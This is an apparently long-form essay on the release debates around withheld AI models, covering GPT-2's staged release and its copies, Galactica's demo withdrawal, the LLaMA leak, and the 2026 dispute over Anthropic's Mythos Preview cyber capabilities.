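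The magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides, including *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. When the US communications regulator was deciding whether to end net neutrality, someone flooded it with comments in favor of ending it. Those comments were easy to spot because nearly all of them used the same format, but GPT-2 could have written each one differently.

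Zelikman's example is a good reply to Rao. A text generator is of little use for planting one false story, but it is useful to someone who wants to look like ten thousand people. But Rao's point about spam filters still applies, because ten thousand accounts leave traces however well written their posts are.

Zelikman also answered the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing new. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. GPT-2 lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.48 on a test made of Wikipedia articles, but from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test that requires following a long passage. He accepted that the gain came from more data and computing, not from a new method.

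He expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. He still favoured withholding the model, because the delay gave lawmakers some chance to respond and let the field practise on a model that wasn't very dangerous. His view carries some weight as evidence because he said his instincts had always favoured release.

### Howard's estimate

Howard estimated what it would cost someone else to reproduce GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken one month to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning). GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard assumed that better software would offset a longer training run, so GPT-2 would need about ten times as much computing.

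Finishing the job in a month would take 80 GPUs. At the time, Amazon rented out a server with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to $100,000 to allow for failed attempts. Someone willing to take ten months could instead buy eight GPUs for $4,000 to $10,000 and a machine to hold them for about $10,000 more, for a total of about $20,000.

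Howard saw reasons in his estimate both for and against releasing GPT-2. Another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy the model, which would give everyone time to prepare. He compared releasing GPT-2 without warning to a "zero-day" in computer security, a flaw that becomes known before anyone can repair it, and he did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as acceptable. But a government that wanted to influence an election could afford the estimated $100,000 far more easily than a student could. Howard thought the only practical defence against such a government was for many people to use the same kind of model to recognise its propaganda and answer it. Keeping the model from those people might therefore weaken the defence without stopping the government.

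He finished by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Anyone who accepts both parts of his argument would probably want a short delay with a fixed end, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane interviewed several of the people responsible.

Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington led the team behind Grover, the generator of fake news articles, which the Allen Institute for AI also supported. His team had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. By his account, OpenAI offered a smaller version through a demonstration page, but did not share the weights or let them change how the model chose its words. They decided to build their own. They worked on it from April to late May, and the largest version took two weeks to train on Google's chips.

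*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that readers found propaganda more trustworthy after the text generator Grover had rewritten it, giving the rewritten versions an average score of 2.42 out of 3 and the human originals 2.19. The team also adapted Grover to recognise its own output. It distinguished human-written from machine-written articles with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the next best detector, and the team took this as an argument for publishing strong generators.

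The 92 per cent figure makes that argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the detector and the generator were snapshots of the same model at two points in its training, and an attacker could train Grover further to change its style. OpenAI found that such fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of detectors for GPT-2.

The team released the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors, and sent the largest generator to researchers who emailed Zellers. He checked applicants by searching for their names online. He told Shevlane that he would have been happy to publish everything but had not wanted to "rub people the wrong way". In September the team published the largest generator, on the grounds that other large models were by then available.

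In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had spent about 200 hours rebuilding GPT-2, announced that he would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority, had taken OpenAI's secrecy for corporate greed, and found the project more exciting because the model was off limits. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described how Russia had used disinformation on social media. Leahy was impressed but still inclined to publish.

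Leahy changed his mind about releasing his model after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe and had stopped publishing by default in 2018. The researcher told him that GPT-2 would do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need to take their time over dangerous systems and the field should get used to letting them. Leahy did not want to become known as the first person to break that norm, so he kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

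Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published a model the size of the full GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had yet done so. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access, and they also wanted to show how easy it was to copy. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

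Salesforce, the business software company, followed in September with a slightly larger model whose users could specify the style and subject of the text. Its researchers described it in *CTRL* (2019) as the largest language model publicly released at the time. They argued that publication helped others reproduce their results and prepare defences. They also said they had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that had hosted the dinner on publication earlier that year.

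Shevlane found that this review was more limited than it sounded. The partner organisations took no part, and the non-profit's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions but did not recommend release. Salesforce, whose announcement had said that releasing the model would "foster transparency", answered the questions privately, made the staff sign confidentiality agreements, and refused to show Shevlane the answers.

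### Free computing from Google

Google supplied computing for all four projects. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen used a programme that gives researchers free time on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Leahy had nearly given up because his allotment was too small. When the programme's staff asked what he was working on, he told them, and they offered him a far more powerful system. The Brown students got their computing time through a contact at their university, and were asked to release the model quietly because Google did not want reporters writing that it had handed out dangerous amounts of computing.

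Gokaslan explained Google's interest to Shevlane. Training code for a large model has to be written for a particular kind of chip, and in early 2019 it was much easier to train something like GPT-2 on TPUs than on Nvidia's GPUs. Each published copy advertised Google's hardware, and companies that wanted to build on it would have to rent TPUs. In August, Nvidia responded by publishing the code for Megatron, a system for training very large models on its own chips.

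The free computing also complicates Howard's estimate, because the price of a copy depended on who was paying. Apart from Howard's figures, the estimates below come from people Shevlane interviewed or cited.

| Estimate by | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | About $100,000 | Renting 80 GPUs for a month, with failed attempts |
| Howard | About $20,000 | Buying eight GPUs and waiting ten months |
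| Leahy | About $43,000 | The computing that Google gave him |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | $500,000 | Ten models on free computing, of which the first was the best |
| Gokaslan | Under $10,000 | One model, trained slowly and without experiments |
| Salesforce researchers | $250,000 | Training the original GPT-2 |

Gokaslan and Cohen's announcement had told readers that they could replicate GPT-2 too. The pair removed the $500,000 figure from it after a reader asked who had half a million dollars lying around. The case for OpenAI's delay depends on whether replication cost closer to $10,000, which nearly all serious wrongdoers could have afforded, or $250,000, which many could not.

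### Laboratories that followed OpenAI

Several companies held models back with much less publicity than OpenAI. Hugging Face, which publicly supported open-source AI, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed. The Israeli company AI21 believed the danger was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia kept the Megatron weights private, according to Cameron, to avoid bad press.

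Labs also withheld systems that were not copies of GPT-2. Facebook did not publish its poker-playing system Pluribus, which could have helped people cheat online. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters. Shevlane asked to interview the researchers involved in these decisions, but none agreed.

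He suggests that companies coordinated more easily than universities because they have internal review, policy staff, and managers who can tell a researcher not to publish. Companies can also use that power for other purposes. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers did not believe that explanation.

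Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something like the full GPT-2, and several laboratories had cooperated without being obliged to.

### Four views of science and society

Shevlane found that the objections to OpenAI's policy drew on four general views of how science relates to society. The people he interviewed seldom argued only about GPT-2.

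The argument that scientific knowledge benefits everyone applied less clearly to GPT-2's weights than to its paper. The paper already conveyed most of what GPT-2 had taught the field, and the weights could also be used to generate text. A senior industry researcher relied on this argument when Shevlane asked what he would do if he came to believe that a model he had built was harmful on balance. He could not imagine such a case, because he believed knowledge is ultimately good.

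Others thought that scientists were powerless to prevent misuse, since a researcher who held something back would be replaced by someone who didn't, and that governments should deal with it. One doctoral student told Shevlane that everything he did would probably be harmful, but that he carried on because someone else would do it if he stopped. Three Salesforce researchers made a similar argument in a paper published alongside CTRL. They wrote that scientists can't be expected to restrain themselves, so governance should focus on the people who adapt and use models. Shevlane points out that this is circular when the researchers making the argument are about to release a model.

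A third group saw the public's reactions as a danger to science. They worried that funding might collapse, as it had in the past, if people expected too much of AI and were disappointed, and that grants might also suffer if people became frightened. They accused OpenAI of damaging the whole field's reputation. A final group thought society should share in decisions about release, and Salesforce claimed to have followed this approach by consulting the Partnership on AI.

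All four beliefs make it easier for a researcher to publish, and Shevlane calls the belief in powerlessness convenient for people who build AI. Convenience doesn't make any of them false. Someone who has watched three groups copy a model in one summer has good reason to feel powerless.

### What the episode shows about motive

The five tests for telling principled from self-interested openness work better for some of these people than for others. Leahy does best on naming evidence, because he publicly invited others to change his mind and was then persuaded. Publishing would have brought him as much attention after the phone call as before it, so his interests had hardly changed when he changed his decision. But he admired the institute whose researcher persuaded him, and he may have valued its approval.

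Zellers disagreed with OpenAI but still delayed releasing his largest model. He gave it to researchers who asked, even though some of them presumably competed with him. But the paper was already finished, so he had less to lose by sharing the model than he would have a few months earlier, and Shevlane notes that the project made for a good publication.

Salesforce does worst, because its chief scientist changed his reason for opposing OpenAI's delay once his own team had a model to publish, and the company then kept its deliberations secret while praising transparency. Outsiders can't tell whether the answers it withheld were embarrassing, but a laboratory committed to openness would be expected to publish at least those answers.

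It is almost impossible to tell from Anandkumar's objection whether she was acting on principle, because she was both a professor and an employee of Nvidia, which gained whenever someone trained a large model. Strong public criticism from her when Nvidia withheld the Megatron weights six months later would have been good evidence of principle. The EFF's motives are easier to judge, because it trained no models and needed no weights, and it also criticized companies' proprietary secrecy in the article that objected to OpenAI's decision. The EFF's job is to campaign for openness, but its objections at least did not come from wanting GPT-2 for an experiment.

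OpenAI was moving away from non-profit status in 2019 and looking for investors, so the press attention was worth money to it. In May it listed what it would consider before each release, including the likelihood of copying and evidence of misuse, but did not say what result would stop a release. Yet it expected the staged release to make it unpopular with other researchers, and it released the full model in November as planned. Its handling of GPT-2 is somewhat better evidence of real concern than that of GPT-3 in 2020, when it kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

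Some of the anger in February 2019 may have come from resentment over credit and had little to do with openness. Shevlane observes that a laboratory claiming its model is newly dangerous is also claiming that the model is new. University researchers working on the same problems already thought that company laboratories got too much of the credit.

One case isn't enough to establish how common each motive was. Shevlane could interview only people who agreed to talk, and could trace only copies whose makers had come forward. Most researchers in the field never had to make a choice about GPT-2. The case is also weak evidence of how the objectors would have treated a model that had already done serious harm, because OpenAI had no such harm to show them.

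## Galactica's withdrawal and the LLaMA leak

Most of OpenAI's critics in 2019 wanted it to publish more. On 15 November 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, published a language model called Galactica in full, with a free online demonstration, and academics objected so strongly that Meta closed the demonstration two days later. In February 2023 Meta offered its next large model, LLaMA, only to researchers who applied. Somebody leaked it within about a week, and a security researcher and two American senators accused Meta of sharing too freely. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended both releases and said the outcry over Galactica had led to the restrictions on LLaMA.

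### A language model for scientists

Meta's team trained Galactica on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts instead of indiscriminately collected web pages. They wanted scientists to use it to summarise research, find citations and predict what proteins do. According to *Galactica* (2022), the paper describing the model, the largest version had 120 billion parameters and scored 20.4 per cent on MATH, a mathematics test. Google's PaLM, with 4.5 times as many parameters, scored 8.8 per cent.

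Ross Taylor, who led the project, later told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that his team of seven or eight people had agreed to build the model into Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. They suspected the public demonstration was premature, but they wanted to be first. The demonstration would also quickly collect examples of what people asked such a model, which would help a small team compete with OpenAI. So Meta had a competitive reason for opening Galactica to everyone, although Taylor also credited its research group with a strong commitment to open science.

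Users soon found serious errors. Galactica gave Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, references to papers that did not exist, some attributed to real scientists. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that he told his followers the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, judged that 85 per cent of an encyclopedia article Galactica wrote about him was false. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS".

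Taylor offered explanations for both kinds of failure. He said his team had raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more varied, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. They had also filtered out offensive words, and the filter blocked harmless queries. Taylor was defending his own work, but anyone can check his explanation for the citations by running the model at a lower temperature, because Meta published it.

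### What Meta withdrew and what it left online

Meta closed the demonstration on the morning of 17 November. Papers with Code, the Meta group behind the project, said it had "paused" the demonstration and that researchers could still obtain the models. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had wanted to make sure people were not misled into using it. Her explanation may be incomplete, because Taylor told Lambert that people would be shocked by the true reasons, which he was not sure he could discuss.

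Galactica's weights remained available on Hugging Face, where Papers with Code had released five sizes of the model, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The edit history of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that on 18 November an employee removed the box for trying the model on the page. The company left the files available under a licence that forbids commercial use. The largest model remained online, with instructions for running it, at Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*. OSU NLP Group's *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B* is a version fine-tuned for chemistry, and *SciDFM* (2024) compared a newer scientific model with two sizes of Galactica.

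Meta withdrew Galactica's online demo after three days but left the model available to download, a distinction missed by accounts that say the model itself was withdrawn. Meta could filter, monitor and change the demo, but it could not recall downloaded copies. Closing the demo protected people, such as students, who might have trusted a false summary. It did very little against deliberate misuse, because anyone with the hardware and skill to run the downloaded model could still use it to mass-produce fake papers.

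### The case against Galactica

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the idea of the product itself. She argued that a language model contains only information about how words are distributed in its training text, so it has no access to truth. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) linked her criticism to a paper that she and her colleague Chirag Shah had published that March, mainly about Google's plans for search. They argued that people looking for information need different ways to explore and make sense of it, which a system that simply produces an answer does not provide. Neither limiting access to approved users nor publishing more of the model would have met this objection.

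Black was more worried about the effect on other people's work. He predicted that plausible fake text would get into real submissions, that scientists would collect citations for papers they had never written, and that other authors would copy the false references. Marcus expected a huge increase in misinformation unless somebody stopped the model. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* added that peer reviewers were already short of time and that a model trained on existing citations would favour authors who are already widely cited.

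These critics mostly attacked the demonstration and what Meta said about it. An essay in Communications of the ACM was unusual in treating the published weights as a problem, on the grounds that Meta had given away both the model and the recipe. The teaching company DeepLearning.AI supported the researchers in its commentary, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, but would have preferred a fuller assessment before the demonstration. In a thread included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 399*, osanseviero, the Hugging Face employee who had removed the trial box, listed the open release first among the things that went well. He evidently saw a difference between publishing a model for researchers and inviting the public to rely on it.

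LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps the driver without replacing her. When the demonstration closed, he wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The driving analogy was reasonable, but on launch day, according to an MIT Technology Review passage reposted by Hasnain, he had promised that users could type a text and Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas. Pineau later complained that people had expected to write their papers with it, which she said was never the intention, but LeCun's promise had given them good reason to expect it.

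OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after Meta closed the demonstration. ChatGPT also invented facts, but it attracted about 100 million monthly users within two months. Bender, one of Galactica's critics, held both systems to the same standard and posted that neither was fit for finding knowledge. She objected equally to a model that anyone could download and one whose weights OpenAI kept private, so hostility to open release can't explain her position. The wider public's reaction is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had clearly stated in its announcement that ChatGPT could invent facts, and it did not have Meta's reputation. Taylor thought that memories of Facebook's role in the 2016 American election made a warm reception for Galactica impossible, however good the model was.

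### LLaMA's application form

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It said the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests while running on a single data-centre GPU. Academics, officials, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta would grant access case by case, for noncommercial research only. Meta said it wanted to help outsiders study bias, toxicity and misinformation in large language models, which few of them could afford to train.

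When someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get access to LLaMA, LeCun replied that Meta had offered Galactica to everyone and received vitriol for it. But a Meta spokesperson told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that the form was consistent with how the company had shared its earlier large language models. These explanations can't both be complete. If the form was Meta's usual practice, the reaction to Galactica did not cause it, and the spokesperson overlooked Galactica as an exception.

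On 3 March, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent of LLaMA, a link that let people download the model from one another's computers without a central host. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who had an official copy, compared it with the leaked version for The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and found that they matched.

A leak becomes likely when a company gives complete copies of a model to many people, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved researcher independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the weights on. The chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent with 100 recipients and about 86 per cent with 1,000. Meta could have vetted people more carefully, and The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited Reddit users who said the company had granted access without much questioning.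 But a company that wants many outsiders to hold the weights has to accept a substantial risk that they will become public.

Meta asked GitHub to remove at least one copy on copyright grounds. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, passed on the notice and warned users against uploading the weights. The notice did not mention danger, but this is weak evidence that Meta was concerned only with its property, since copyright gave it a quick way to have files removed whatever its reason. The requests could get copies taken off websites but could not stop the torrent, so they mainly affected people who wanted to obey the law.

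### Who objected to the leak

The strongest criticism came from people concerned with security and policy. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea and predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now in the worst place of all, fairly closed to the public but open to any criminal who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that nobody knew the full abilities of these models, so distributing each one widely was a gamble. He thought Facebook had chosen openness to distinguish itself from competitors.

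Clark's warning suited his employer, Anthropic, which sells access to models that it keeps private. He had also urged caution in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI and telephoned Connor Leahy. OpenAI withheld its strongest models too, so his employer's interest was the same in both cases.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. In their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they conceded that full access permits research that closed services do not, and that open models can stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, and that its paper and documentation contained little about preventing abuse. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered a controlled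 service or a restricted environment, both forms of structured access.

Their main example was weaker than their questions. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. That shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but a fraudster hardly needs a language model to write one such note. A program that holds hundreds of these conversations at once, each adapted to its victim, would have been a better example.

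Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that disinformation already cost very little to produce and that models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years. They thought the biggest threat from language models, in both disinformation and fraud, was probably personalised conversation rather than cheaper text. Kapoor later led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, which develops the same reasoning.

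Independent developers welcomed the leak. Shawn Presser, who helped distribute the files, looked forward to private assistants that people could train on their own emails. Di Ferrante thought open systems would prevent OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers. Both wanted to use LLaMA, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they supported open release on principle.

Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research laboratory, had reason to welcome a strong free model, but she objected to the breach of trust in the LLaMA leak. She said that ignoring the terms on which people share their work makes others less willing to share. Her objection could be self-interested, since academics need companies to keep trusting them with models, but a researcher who wanted only the weights would probably have kept quiet.

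### Whether anyone changed standards

Among the people reporters named, Galactica's critics, the LLaMA leak's critics and those who liked the leak barely overlapped. Galactica's critics studied language, vision and the practice of science, and feared that readers would believe false text. The leak's critics worked on security and public policy and feared deliberate abuse. Those who liked the leak were mostly developers. In his remark about vitriol, however, LeCun treated "people" as a single group that had attacked Meta for giving everyone a model and then complained about filling in a form.

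Marcus is the clearest link between the disputes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) quotes him later calling the regulation of open-source AI the most important unresolved issue in the immediate term, which fits his earlier alarm about Galactica. Hugging Face also followed Meta's decisions both times. It left up the Galactica weights that Meta had published, and its head told users not to upload the LLaMA weights that Meta had not. In 2019 it had likewise waited for OpenAI before publishing a larger model of its own. A company that hosts other people's models has legal and commercial reasons to respect their wishes, and either could explain this consistency.

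Meta changed its position more than any of these people. It published Galactica openly in November 2022, restricted LLaMA in February 2023, and released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 with weights that anyone could download. Its policy later moved in both directions. Some of the many people who posted anonymously or whom journalists didn't quote may still have been hypocritical.

### The predictions and the later record

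The table compares the main predictions with what happened afterwards.

| Prediction | Later record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fake science will slip into real submissions (Black, on Galactica) | ChatGPT could produce similar text within two weeks | How much fake text came from Galactica |
| Personalised spam and phishing will surge (Ladish, on LLaMA) | By June 2023 the senators could cite automated Tinder profiles and conversations, but no case of fraud with LLaMA | How many frauds since then have used private copies |
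| Someone will find a dangerous ability in a widely copied model (Clark) | By February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attack on software that had succeeded through an open model | What people have found since, in much stronger models |
| Open models will prevent a monopoly (Di Ferrante) | Two studies from 2025 found them 70 to 90 per cent cheaper than equally capable closed models | How much of this competition the leak caused |
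| Companies will trust researchers less (Biderman) | Meta released Llama 2 openly within five months | Whether other companies became more cautious |

Predictions of harm are much harder to check than predictions of benefit. A developer who builds something useful on LLaMA usually announces it, and the price of an open model is public. A fraudster who runs the model at home leaves no record with Meta, and his victim sees only a message that a person might have written. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in March 2023 that they knew of no documented cases of malicious use, this was fair evidence against a sudden wave of obvious attacks but poor evidence about careful criminals. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had the same weakness. Researchers could measure part of the harm if police forces or banks recorded whether fraudulent messages came from a language model and, where they seize a computer,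 which model.

The benefits are easier to see but harder to attribute to the leak. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA, and the senators noted that it went offline soon after its release because of false and troubling answers. Meta's form was meant for university research groups like this one, so Alpaca is better evidence for giving researchers access than for letting everyone have the weights. Björkegren reports that many variants of Llama came onto the market, that Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with open models, and that Llama models had nearly 350 million downloads by 2024. But most of the period he describes came after Meta deliberately released Llama 2.

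The leak gave people without Meta's approval about four and a half extra months with LLaMA. Its harms and benefits are what they did with the model in that time, plus any influence the leak had on Meta's decision to publish Llama 2. Meta may have concluded that openness did little harm, or simply that it was good for business. Taylor thought LLaMA had succeeded by following OpenAI and then doing the same thing in the open. Either way, Meta was still sending takedown requests in March but gave away a stronger model in July, so people who had used the leaked copy could reasonably say that the company had come to agree with them.

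## The charge that withholding a model is marketing

A laboratory that keeps a model private can be suspected of using its warnings as advertising. In 2019, François Chollet called the GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt. The accusation returned much louder in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but declined to sell it to the public because it was skilled at breaking into computers.

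Claiming that a model is dangerous can benefit its developer in several ways. Customers hear that the model is powerful but cannot test it. Investors may value the company more highly if it seems to have technology that nobody else has. Frightened lawmakers may pass rules, such as compulsory testing, that a large company can afford to follow but a small rival or a group that publishes its weights cannot.

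Some people who call withholding a model marketing think the danger is invented. Others think it is real but exaggerated, and others accept the danger but object that it is also convenient for the company. People often shift from one claim to another, showing that a warning is convenient and concluding that it is false.

### What each version predicts

The versions of the charge imply different things about who loses out from the restriction, what outsiders find when they test the model, and when the company releases it. For comparison, the table also includes a warning that the company loses something by giving.

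| The danger is... | Who pays for the restriction | What outsiders find | When release comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Almost nobody, since the model is nothing special | No unusual ability, or the company refuses to let them look | When the publicity has done its work, whatever the state of the safeguards |
| Real but exaggerated | The company, a little | A real ability, smaller than the company claimed, which cheaper models partly share | Fairly soon, with modest safeguards |
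| Real and convenient | The company, which earns much of it back in reputation or sales | The ability that the company described | When safeguards exist and the business is ready |
| Real and costly to admit | The company, which does not get the money back | The ability that the company described | Only when safeguards exist, even if rivals release first |

Testing a model cannot distinguish a warning that benefits the company from one that loses it money, because the danger is equally real in both cases. The only way to tell them apart is to look at what the company does when safety and profit conflict.

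### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers, some of whom might be careless, to have similar models before long.

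Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

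The arrangement combines structured access with coordinated disclosure. For many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April. A company that had made up its findings would be foolish to commit to them this way.

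Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. According to Mint, that was five times the price of Opus, Anthropic's previous best model.

The $100 million in credits was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Mint also reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, so the credits were worth a little more than one day's sales. That is their value at list price, which is more than they cost Anthropic to supply. They also led some of the world's largest companies to rely on an expensive product. Keeping the model from everyone else probably cost Anthropic more, though nobody outside the company can say how much a wider release would have earned.

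Even that cost is uncertain. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relayed a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, Anthropic could not have made the sales it gave up. Safety and a shortage of chips can both be real reasons, but Anthropic would obviously prefer to announce safety.

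### The accusers

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave the clearest account of the commercial motive in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. She called fear "the ultimate sales pitch", noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and recalled that little had happened after OpenAI released GPT-2. She also admitted that, without seeing the model, she could not judge how much of the warning was scaremongering.

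Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, went further in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, calling the security story "ALL marketing and basically no evidence". He found in Anthropic's technical documentation that the company's Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the "sandbox" that normally contains an attack, and started from crashes that the older Opus 4.6 had already found. This seriously limits what the test can show about attacks on real users, but the test is still useful as a measure of whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

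Gary Marcus, who had attacked Galactica in 2022, made a similar point about the sandbox. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the new model was only incrementally better than recent ones. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. Yet he thought the danger was exaggerated but real, and he took the demonstration as proof that governments needed to get their rules in order.

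NewsX's *Mythos drama* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, posted "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". Taken literally, the post alleges motivated reasoning rather than marketing, since people who delude themselves believe their own warnings. LeCun has a stake of his own, because his company, AMI Labs, is pursuing an alternative to large language models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that he said at the VivaTech conference that such models offered no path to human-level intelligence.

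Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who had defended full disclosure in 2001, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not explain. A reader replied that without those figures Schneier could not know Anthropic's claim was false either. Schneier had written in 2001 that a selfish motive does not make information bad.

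These critics relied heavily on the same evidence, a test by the security company AISLE. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Schneier, Ottenheimer, Marcus and the writer Cal Newport all quoted it. LeCun's post was also a reply to AISLE. Their five opinions therefore shouldn't be counted as five independent reasons for doubt.

### The test with small models

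AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported that all eight models recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open model worked out the whole problem, but another declared the code sound.

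Fort had made the task much easier than the one Mythos Preview faced. He cut out the faulty code, explained where it belonged in the system, and asked only about that code. Most of the work of finding a flaw is deciding where to look among hundreds of thousands of files.

A more serious problem emerged within two days, when a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code and it reported a flaw there too. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but three also flagged the repaired code every time, and only one was right in every run. A flag from a model that always flags both versions has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it does not help distinguish faulty code from repaired code. For those three models, Fort's original result was therefore much weaker than it had looked.

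Fort published this correction in the same post, along with the full transcripts. He argues that the correction supports his main claim, that the system for checking a model's reports matters more than the model. His company sells such a system. He also says that his tests did not show open models finding a flaw and building an attack unaided.

Another company, Vidoc Security, tried to repeat Anthropic's results with better models that the public could already use. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 recognised the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Anthropic conceded much of this in May, writing that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws.

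### Outside measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

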